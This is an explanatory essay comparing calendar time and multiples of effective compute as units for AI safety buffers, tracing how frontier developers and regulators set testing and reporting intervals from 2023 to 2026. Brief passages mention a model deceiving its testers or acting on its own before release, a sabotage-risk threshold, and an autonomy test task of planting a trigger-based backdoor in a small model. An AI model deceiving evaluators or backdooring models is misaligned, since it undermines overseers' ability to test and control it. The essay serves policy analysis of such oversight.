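# Months or Multiples of Compute: The Unit of an AI Safety Buffer

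## What a safety buffer does and how months convert into compute

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and several of the largest have promised to strengthen their protections before a model acquires those abilities. A safety buffer is the margin they leave for doing so, measured from the test result that triggers a response to the level of ability at which the model becomes dangerous under its current protections. Some developers state the buffer in calendar time, usually months. Others state it in multiples of effective compute, which counts both the computation used to train a model and improvements in training methods. The two units are interchangeable only while AI progress keeps a steady and known pace.

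### Thresholds and safeguards in one case

Biological weapons are the usual example. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early outline of such promises from a nonprofit that tests AI models, starts from the fact that a person with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous pathogen today. A future language model might supply that expertise to people who lack it by walking them through the laboratory protocols. The model's developer would need information security strong enough to keep any malicious actor from stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since a thief could remove any restrictions. The developer would also have to stop users from getting the model's help with weapons, through monitoring, usage restrictions or training the model to refuse. METR wants the protection against theft in place before the developer builds the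 model, and the protection against misuse in place before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff.

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards than it has. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets it at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy them. Nobody can observe this ability directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), points out that nobody can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI help as an experiment. Testers can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. So the developer picks a score on tests of this kind that a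 model should reach before it reaches the capability threshold, and treats that score as the signal to act. This score is the alert threshold, and the safety buffer is the gap between it and the capability threshold.

### Preventing overshoot and buying time

Developers need a safety buffer because they can't test a model continuously or switch on new safeguards immediately. The buffer keeps a model from passing the capability threshold unnoticed between tests, and it gives people time to build the safeguards. Shah and colleagues name both purposes in a single sentence, which may be why discussions of buffers often treat them as one. But a buffer can fail at each purpose in a different way, and a buffer large enough for one can be too small for the other.

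Overshoot means passing the threshold before a test has detected that the model was close to it. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) explained why this is hard to avoid: developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model partway through training takes effort, and a serious evaluation can take a long time because the testers may have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic therefore chose to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to aim for a sixfold buffer.

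The buffer is larger than the evaluation interval to allow for the worst case. Suppose a model falls just short of the alert threshold at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, putting it almost 4x past the alert threshold and leaving a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the capability threshold. Training can continue during that last stretch while the testers finish their work. With a buffer of only 4x, the model could reach the capability threshold by the time of the test meant to give warning. Anthropic also planned for what to do if a model passed the capability threshold despite the buffer. It would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would help decide whether the danger called for deleting them.

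Whether a buffer is long enough depends on a safeguard's lead time, the calendar time from the start of work to completion. Anthropic, for example, expected its stronger security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, along with outside audits and repeated attempts by expert attackers to break in. If such a programme takes nine months and the buffer lasts six, the model reaches the capability threshold three months before the safeguards are ready.

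The company can then pause. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on this. Anthropic expected that it might train a model that barely passed the alert test but was still slightly below the level of real concern, and then wait for the safeguards. A developer that really will stop loses money and market position if its buffer is shorter than the lead time, but the short buffer does not by itself create danger. A developer that will not stop needs a buffer that covers the whole lead time. Pausing is not a fallback for overshoot, because a developer can pause in time only if a test has shown that the threshold is near.

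The two jobs also use the same margin. In the worst case above, the gap between tests uses up 4x of the 6x, leaving the people building safeguards whatever time the remaining 1.5x represents.

### What effective compute counts

Plain training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. A year later, it trains a second model with the same number of operations but better algorithms, and the second model scores higher on every test. Reaching those scores with the old algorithms would have taken, say, 2.8 × 10^25 operations, so the second model has 2.8 times the effective compute of the first.

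Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match a model's performance. Researchers share this idea but differ over how to choose the baseline and the measure of performance. Google's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* roughly estimates that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

The same measure applies to improvements made after the main training run, called post-training enhancements. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain as each enhancement. One example is Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times its training compute, on benchmarks of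 factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1 percent as much compute as Toolformer's original training. Most of the enhancements in the survey improved results on at least one benchmark by more than a 5x increase in training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that those figures overstate the general effect, since a model that has learned to use a calculator has not become 20 times better at everything. They also had to take their numbers from other researchers' experiments and have little confidence in any single number. The finding still matters for safety buffers because a model that passed its tests can move towards the capability threshold without another large training run. A 5x gain in a dangerous domain would use up most of a 6x buffer. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested their own buffer, with protections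 starting at capability levels below those that currently look hazardous.

### The conversion formula

Three quantities connect the units. Let B be the buffer as a multiple of effective compute, G the annual growth multiple (the factor by which effective compute grows in a year) and T the time in years that the buffer lasts. After one year effective compute has grown by a factor of G, after two years by G × G, and after T years by G^T. The buffer runs out when G^T equals B. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

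**T = ln B / ln G**

The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10x buffer lasts one year and a 100x buffer lasts two. A logarithm measures how many multiplications by a fixed factor make up a number, and at a constant growth rate each multiplication takes the same amount of time. Any base gives the same answer, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one. To double the length of its buffer, a developer therefore has to square the multiple, for example from 6x to 36x. Conversely, a buffer of T years corresponds to a multiple of G^T.

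For G, the figure most convenient to start from is one that Anthropic published in October 2024. It estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown by about 35x a year on average between 2018 and 2024, and gave three components:

- 4.2x a year from growth in the computation used for training
- 2.8x a year from algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance
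- 3x a year from post-training enhancements

The components multiply because a better algorithm gets more out of every unit of a larger computation. Their product is 4.2 × 2.8 × 3, or about 35.

The natural logarithm of 35 is 3.56, so a 4x step in effective compute lasts 1.39 / 3.56 = 0.39 years, or about 4.7 months. A 6x buffer lasts 1.79 / 3.56 = 0.50 years, or about 6 months. The 1.5x that remains in the worst case described earlier lasts about six weeks. That would be enough to finish a round of testing, which Anthropic's 2024 policy aimed to conclude within about a month, but it seems too short to build a serious security programme. At this rate of growth, then, a 6x buffer with tests every 4x prevents overshoot, but most of the lead time has to come from a pause.

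### How firm the 35x figure is

Anthropic estimated the 35x historical pace to define a dangerous acceleration in AI research, not to size buffers. It set the threshold at two average years of progress within one year, which is 35 squared, and rounded that to 1,000x. Its 2026 policy still used the 2018–2024 pace as the reference point. The 35x figure is a past average, and some of its parts are better supported than others.

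The algorithmic component comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that better pre-training algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to growth of 1.8x to 6.3x a year. With the other two components held fixed, G could lie between roughly 22 and 80, and a 6x buffer would last 6.9 months at the low end of that range and 4.9 months at the high end. Because the buffer's length depends on the logarithm of G, a more than threefold uncertainty in G changes it by only two months.

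The evidence for the post-training component is even weaker. Anthropic called its 3x figure an "informal estimate" and cited no source. Without that component, G would be about 12, and a 6x buffer would last almost nine months.

### Why the unit matters

If G were constant and everyone knew its value, the choice of unit would not matter. At 35x a year, "6x" and "six months" are the same commitment. The dispute over units is about what happens when G changes or the estimate of it is wrong.

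*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from one correction to the balance between model size and training data. The gains were also far smaller for models trained with little compute. An annual average of such uneven gains may be a poor guide to progress in any particular six months.

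AI could also change G by doing AI research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* gives the example of a company whose training compute requirements halve every 12 months at first, then every 4 months once AI does part of the research. Better software would then contribute 8x a year instead of 2x.

Anthropic defines a dangerous acceleration as two years of progress in one. At that rate, a 6x buffer would last three months instead of six. If the company could test twice as often, tests at every 4x would still fall before the capability threshold and protect against overshoot, but the people building safeguards would have half the time. A developer that had promised six months would have to set the alert threshold 35x below the capability threshold, and so find signs of danger in a much weaker model. It would also have to foresee the acceleration,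 because an alert threshold set with the old value of G would give it only three months.

Shah and colleagues plan for an acceleration of this kind. They assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, but make no assumption about the rate of progress per calendar month. They also expect that AI will have to take over much of the mitigation work. If that work sped up as much as everything else, three months would allow as much of it as six had, and the developer with the 6x buffer would have lost nothing.

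## Which units AI companies and regulators have used, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promised to test their models for dangerous abilities at fixed multiples of effective compute. By the end of February 2026, all three had dropped these multiples. They replaced them partly with calendar deadlines and otherwise mostly with their own judgement about when to test.

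### The first rules, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, Anthropic began with two triggers for testing a model. It would test after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to cover post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning and better tools. The company aimed for a 6x buffer, which would leave at least a factor of 1.5 while its testers finished their work.

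Anthropic also used the 6x figure to judge whether an alarm had come too early, meaning more than 6x below the capability threshold. If a model set off an alarm and the next set of safeguards wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and make this check. If the alarm was too early, staff could write harder tests, but the board had to approve the policy change before training resumed. Anthropic expected to tighten the numbers for more dangerous models, perhaps by testing every 2x or by widening the buffer to allow for the pace of post-training work.

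In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind set a longer interval of every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither company gave a number for its buffer, and Google DeepMind promised only that its buffer would be adequate.

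OpenAI's rule was the strictest of the three on paper because it required testing at each doubling of effective compute, which takes about ten weeks at the historical pace of 35x a year. Google DeepMind's 6x interval between tests was as large as Anthropic's entire buffer. Google DeepMind would have needed a 9x buffer to give its testers the same 1.5x allowance as Anthropic's.

### How a multiple became a pass mark

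To create a 6x buffer, test designers have to choose a score that a model will reach with one-sixth of the compute at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic's tests for autonomy, the ability to gather resources and survive online without human help, are one example.

Anthropic listed five sample tasks that should each take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to add a feature to Flask, a widely used web-programming library. In another, it had to fine-tune a small open model to behave normally except when asked for its birthday. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because the company thought developers could easily raise a 10 percent success rate much higher. Each attempt could cost up to about $1,000 in computation, roughly the price of an expert's working day. The alert threshold was passing half of the tasks.

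Anthropic said it chose a cautious pass mark of 50 percent to create the safety buffer, but it didn't explain why 50 percent corresponds to 6x. To show that it does, testers would need to know how the pass rate on these tasks rises with effective compute and where on that curve the real danger begins, and Anthropic published neither. The pass mark was a reasonable guess at an early warning, but nobody had yet shown that the tests met the 6x target.

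The definition of the capability threshold provided some of the protection. A model counted as dangerous if post-training work could make it dangerous for less than 1 percent of its training cost. Toolformer learned to use its tools for about 0.1 percent, so a similar gain would have been within the limit, provided the testers knew the technique and tried it.

### Anthropic's first year under the rule

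In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and listed four shortfalls. Its latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read to require. Some tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.

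The remaining shortfall was that, in one domain that Anthropic did not name, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer. The company wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the late tests, since effective compute growing at 35x a year increases by only about 3 percent in three days. The missing elicitation techniques matter more, because a test that understates a model's ability uses up part of the buffer unnoticed. Single post-training techniques have produced gains on some benchmarks equivalent to 5x the compute or more. Anthropic thought a large understatement was unlikely, and it began to track such gaps.

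Anthropic defended the missing 6x margin by saying that capabilities were, at that time, improving fairly smoothly with scale. If capabilities improve smoothly, a model that scores far below the danger level is probably some way from reaching it, even if nobody can express the distance as a multiple of compute. Anthropic added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The assumption of smoothness has since become harder to rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of its models, lists a possible sudden change in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned AI.

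### The revision of October 2024

Anthropic kept the 4x trigger in its second policy and doubled the calendar interval to six months. Under the wording in force in May 2025, Anthropic would fully assess a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a 4x increase in effective compute would bring, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and elicitation in months because it had no more precise measure of their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

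Anthropic had found that a three-month schedule led its teams to test often when they needed to test thoroughly and improve their methods. The late round in 2024 fits that account, since staff spent the extra three days on better elicitation.

But by a rough estimate from Anthropic's own figures, the longer interval could let a model exceed the old 6x buffer without reaching either trigger. Under the new rule, a model could be almost 4x ahead through pre-training and also have almost six months of post-training gains. Anthropic informally put post-training gains at 3x a year, or 1.73x in six months. Multiplying that by the 4x from pre-training gives about 6.9x. With a three-month limit, the total would have been about 5.3x (4 × 1.32), within the old buffer.

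The comparison is hypothetical, because Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in the same revision. It called a precise buffer an aspirational goal and wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict one with confidence. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible post-training techniques. They also had to forecast informally how much the test results would improve before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

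If staff could not make the argument, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This rule served partly as a buffer, because doubt alone was enough to require stronger safeguards. The company has acted on the rule. In 2026 it reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that, although it could not tell whether they had passed them, it had put the relevant safeguards in place.

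Anthropic kept the 4x figure and planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It described this method as an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI drop their multiples

Google DeepMind removed both numbers from its framework in February 2025. Under version 2.0, it would regularly test its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It kept the idea of a safety buffer and allowed itself to test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress became too fast for the existing margin.

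OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, dropping the 2x trigger and tying most of its testing to products. The new rules covered every frontier model it planned to release, any agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advanced the frontier, and updates with unexpectedly large gains.

A release is a convenient time to test, because the company has a finished model and a decision to make about it. But releases are a poor measure of time or progress, since two releases can be six weeks or a year apart, and the second model can be slightly better than the first or far better. A rule tied to release also gives less warning about a model that the company uses only internally, so the clauses on agents and unexpected gains matter.

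### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

In 2025 the EU published a code of practice for the same developers, and California passed a law. Anthropic believes that its policy and others like it helped inform such rules, under which developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Neither the code nor the law includes any of the companies' multiples.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose and justify. They may define those points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. They must also build a safety margin into their risk criteria. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards, but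 the Code sets no size or unit for it. The Code does set firm numbers for reporting, such as requiring signatories, with some exceptions, to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves more to the developer. It sets no testing interval and no buffer. Large developers must describe how they set and assess their capability thresholds, and must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

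Both laws do use compute to determine who has to comply. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. These thresholds count only operations, so they exclude gains from better algorithms, which multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year according to the estimate behind Anthropic's 35x figure.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports, 2026

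Just before it next rewrote its policy, Anthropic was already using a trigger with no number. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, because its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

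Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, extended this approach. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats it considers and the safeguards in place. Between reports, it publishes an analysis whenever it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. If it concludes that a model it has started using internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy contains no 4x trigger and does not define "significantly".

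At 35x a year, effective compute grows 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six, so the new interval is, on average, roughly comparable to the old one. But the new interval governs when Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, while the 4x rule governed when it ran tests, including tests in the middle of a training run. Anthropic still runs capability evaluations and includes their results in the reports, but it no longer commits to running them at a particular point during training. That commitment was the part of the 2023 scheme aimed most directly at overshoot.

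Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite concern thresholds more than intervals. The company had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results of such studies remained ambiguous, partly because they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. No evaluation interval can fix that problem, because if the decisive test takes longer than the gap between models, its result always applies to an older model than the one the company has to decide about.

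Anthropic also changed its position on pausing, which affects how large a buffer it needs. The 2023 scheme relied on a pause to provide the time that a 6x buffer did not. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to delay if it clearly leads its competitors on a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. It explained that a developer that stops alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace. In a close race with careless rivals, Anthropic may still pause but has not promised to. Without a dependable pause, the buffer has to cover the safeguards' whole lead time, and version 3.0 does not specify the buffer's length.

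Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July 2026. Version 3.1, effective on 2 April, stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, effective on 8 July, kept the schedule of one report every three to six months but allowed each report to describe the company's position up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be more thorough than the documents it issues with each model, and last-minute developments made that difficult. If reports come six months apart, the information in the latest one can be almost seven months old when the next appears, and only the analyses published in between update it. Version 3.4 still uses multiples of compute, mainly in a footnote explaining what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed.

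### Waiting periods counted in days

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed another kind of calendar rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His principles for legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks that a full stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to get through this stage safely.

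Anthropic immediately adopted a small version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

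Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. On what he considers the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude models would follow once self-improvement takes off, the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. At the historical pace, effective compute grows by about 15 percent in 14 days, and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 over the period Amodei proposes for the law.

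A waiting period can guarantee people some time with a new model before that model speeds up work on its successor. It is not a safety buffer in the usual sense, because it applies regardless of a model's test results or how close the model is to a threshold. Two weeks might be enough for a round of testing if the testers are ready to start, but it is far too short for a security programme that takes months.

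### What replaced the multiples

The table sets out the rules in the order in which they appeared.

| Date | Developer or law | When to test or report | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Test every 4x and every 3 months | 6x |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Test at every 2x or major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Test every 6x and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Adequate" |
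| October 2024 | Anthropic | Test at 4x or after 6 months of post-training gains | Argument and informal forecast |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Test regularly and after exceptional jumps | Adjustable, no figure |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Test at major releases and unexpected gains | No figure |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Test at self-chosen points; report every 6 months | Suited to the risk, no figure |
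| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Report every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Report every 3 to 6 months and after significant jumps | None |

Anthropic's 6x is the only number in the last column, and it lasted 13 months. The rules use months to set how often a developer tests its models or reports on them. None of them sets the alert threshold a given number of months ahead of danger. Over this period, the rules moved from compute to calendar time for setting intervals, and from compute to judgement for setting the buffer.

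Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer because it could not measure the distance to a threshold. A six-month buffer would have required the same measurement, plus a forecast of the pace of progress. Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval because the shorter one produced worse tests. Neither decision was based on a finding that time is the better unit for a margin.

Judgement can also be the more cautious method, as when Anthropic added safeguards for models it could not clear, but it gives outsiders little to check. The 4x rule only partly fixed this, since the company chose the datasets used to measure the 4x. Still, a developer that names a number can miss it, and in 2024 Anthropic had to report missing one. Anyone can count the months between two Risk Reports, but Anthropic decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last.

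## The case for measuring the buffer in effective compute

A model becomes dangerous because of what it can do, which depends on the computation, data and research that went into it. The date matters only because those inputs usually grow with time. A buffer in effective compute measures how much further the inputs can grow before a model reaches the capability threshold, while a buffer in months does this only if someone has correctly forecast their growth rate.

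### Why capability follows compute more closely than the date

Shah and colleagues support their assumption of smooth progress with studies of benchmark scores. In 2024, Owen found that overall scores on two broad benchmarks were predictable to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and colleagues compared many families of models and found that something like general competence rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

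The main reason to prefer compute is that a forecast by date needs these relationships too, plus a guess at how fast companies will buy chips and improve their algorithms. The studies don't show that compute is precise enough to set the buffer, since an error of 20 points is large when the alert threshold is a pass mark of 50 percent.

The choice of unit would matter most if AI took over AI research. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that capability would then jump sharply over time. It could still rise smoothly relative to inputs, because the jump would come from a surge in automated research effort.

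*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical model of such a period, therefore measures time in accumulated research capacity instead of months. In its scenario, a lab working at full speed finishes the period in 18 months. If the lab halves the compute it spends on research, it finishes 4.1 months late. If the lab's total compute weren't growing, the same cut would delay it by 7.5 months. The lab needs the same amount of research in both cases, but how many months that takes depends on how fast its compute grows.

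### A fixed six-month interval when the pace doubles

Suppose a developer has a 6x buffer and tests its models every six months. At the historical pace of 35x a year, effective compute grows by the square root of 35, or 5.9x, between tests. A model just short of the alert threshold at one test will still be just below the capability threshold at the next. The rule barely works, because it fails at any pace above 36x a year (6 × 6).

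If the pace doubles, annual growth becomes 1,225x (35 × 35), and effective compute grows 35x in six months. The model that just missed the alert threshold passes the capability threshold after about three months. By the next test, its effective compute is almost six times the capability threshold. For three months the company has been training, and perhaps using, a model that needs stronger safeguards than it has. This can happen without anyone breaking the rule or seeing a test result that would have warned them.

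If the developer had tested at every 4x increase instead, the test would have come after 2.3 months, before the model reached the capability threshold. Nobody would have had to notice the acceleration or amend the policy.

The table repeats the calculation for four rates of growth. The 9x and 81x rates come from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which uses them as an example to explain what doubling the pace means.

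| Annual growth | Growth between six-month tests | Time to use up a 6x buffer | Time until a 4x test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 3x | 9.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 35x | 5.9x | 6.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 81x (9x doubled) | 9x | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 1,225x (35x doubled) | 35x | 3.0 months | 2.3 months |

A doubling makes six months too long to wait between tests, even from the slower starting point. The compute rule also saves effort when progress is slow, because at 9x a year the developer can test less than once every seven months.

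When the testing interval and the buffer are both multiples of effective compute, a developer can compare them without knowing how fast effective compute is growing. Google's 2024 rule works this way. It sets the testing interval at 6x, and a footnote sets a minimum for the "adequate" buffer: a model should pass the alert tests before it comes within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold.

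A developer with a calendar rule can shorten the interval when progress speeds up, as Google DeepMind's later framework allows, but someone has to notice the speedup first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the company's commitments on testing frequency at 10 percent, partly because a jump may be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. To work out how much to shorten the interval, the developer would also have to estimate the growth of effective compute.

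The compute rule does put more pressure on the testers. When the pace doubles, the six weeks between a 4x test and the end of a 6x buffer shrink to about three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that it takes between a few days and a couple of weeks to test whether a model has the particular skills that stand between an attacker and serious harm. Unexpected findings add to that time. Three weeks could be enough, but it is less than the month Anthropic allowed itself in 2024. An earlier trigger helps only if the company has enough staff to respond in time or will delay training until the testers finish.

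### Jumps within a single training run

The calculations so far are based on steady growth, but a developer's own models improve in steps, and one large training run can cover several multiples at once.

Suppose a company's latest model took 10^25 operations to train and fell just short of the alert threshold when tested. The next day, the company starts a 90-day run of 10^26 operations with algorithms twice as efficient, so the finished model will have 20 times the effective compute of the old one. If the computation is spread evenly over the run, the new model matches the old one's effective compute on about day 5, reaches 4x on day 18 and passes the capability threshold, at 6x, on day 27. The next six-month test is then still five months away. Under a 4x rule, the company would test on day 18 and have nine days to finish before the model reached the capability threshold.

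Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent on a task in one step. They describe GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately tricky reasoning test called Hindsight Neglect. In both cases, training compute had increased roughly tenfold or more. With so few models across such a wide range of compute, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues conclude that very large jumps appear to be rare, particularly when researchers measure at closely spaced levels of compute. Unlike a calendar rule, a 4x rule guarantees that spacing.

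Testing during a training run is more urgent for some dangers than for others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually requires a widely available model, so a developer can deal with it closer to release. But a model could cause harm before release if it can act on its own or deceive its testers, or if a sophisticated attacker steals its weights during training.

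Anthropic applied the idea most directly in its 2025 policy. If one of its models needed stronger security that was not yet in place, the company would monitor later models during pre-training and pause any run that reached the earlier model's effective compute. In the example above, the run would pause on about day 5. A date fixed in advance could not replace this check, because the day a new model catches up depends on the run's size and efficiency.

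A test in the middle of a run, on day 18 for example, could miss abilities that the finished model will have. In 2023 Anthropic warned that an unfinished model may perform worse than its compute suggests, because it has not yet gone through the later fine-tuning stages, and that performance may not rise in proportion to compute during training. Anthropic's answer was to fine-tune the unfinished model for the test and rely on the buffer to cover the remaining gap. The fine-tuning makes each test take longer, and this run has nine days available.

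### How each unit behaves in a pause

Suppose a developer with a 6x buffer gets an alert and needs nine months to improve its security. It trains for two more months, then stops for the other seven. If effective compute grows 35x a year during training, those two months use up a factor of 1.8, which leaves 3.3x. If nothing else about the model changes, the developer still has 3.3x when it resumes.

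With a six-month buffer, the developer would have four months left when it stopped training, and those months would run out during the pause. The developer would then have to treat an unchanged model as if it had reached the threshold, or ignore its own deadline. It could avoid this by stopping the clock during pauses, but then it would be counting only training time, which is already a rough measure of compute.

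The 3.3x buffer can shrink even without further training, because users and researchers keep finding better prompts and tools for an existing model. Anthropic informally estimates these gains at 3x a year, which would reduce the buffer to about 1.7x in seven months. A developer would notice this loss only if its measure of effective compute included post-training gains as well as pre-training. Shah and colleagues are particularly concerned about techniques that outsiders discover and can apply through ordinary access to a model, because many users could suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested.

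The multiple may also run out faster after a pause than before it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. In the model, installed compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles every twelve because of diminishing returns. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years it would need 5.74 months, although the capability gap has not changed.

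These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real countries, but the mechanism also applies to a single company. On Gan's growth assumptions, progress that took six months before a two-year pause would take about 1.7 months after it. The company would also have 16 times as many chips (or their equivalent), so its first new training run could be 16 times larger without taking longer. Tests triggered by compute would still happen during that run. The 3.3x buffer would protect against overshoot as well as before, but it would give people much less time to finish any safeguards left incomplete during the pause.

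### Progress at other companies

A developer cannot tell from its own compute how much time the world has. While the developer pauses with its buffer intact, a competitor can train a model that passes the same capability threshold. For this reason, in 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

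Defenders of the compute buffer can reply that it has a narrower purpose, which is to keep a developer from building a dangerous model without the safeguards for it. A competitor's progress does not make the developer's own model more capable, and a promise of six months would not slow the competitor either. A developer could also measure the distance for the world's most capable model, as Anthropic did in its 2025 policy when it defined a dangerous acceleration by that model's effective compute.

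The reply works for safeguards on the developer's own model, such as security for its weights or filters on its answers. It works less well for defences in the rest of society, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which must be ready when the first dangerous model appears, whoever builds it. Applying the multiple to all developers would require knowing how efficient each competitor's private algorithms are. For these defences, an estimated date is more useful than one company's distance from a threshold.

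### General performance and specific dangers

A multiple based on general performance can also be wrong for a particular danger. Two models can have similar overall scores even though one is much better at the laboratory skills that a weapon-maker lacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns of such cases and notes that a model trained mainly on biological sequences may need close examination even below the compute level at which a developer normally tests. For a model like that, "6x away" on a general scale could be a very poor measure of how close it is to a dangerous capability.

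Research on scaling supports this objection. Owen's study found that overall benchmark scores were roughly predictable, but scores on individual tasks often were not. Shah and colleagues add that researchers have made some sudden gains look smooth by changing how they scored them, but often only after seeing the gains. Safety depends on whether the model can complete the dangerous task.

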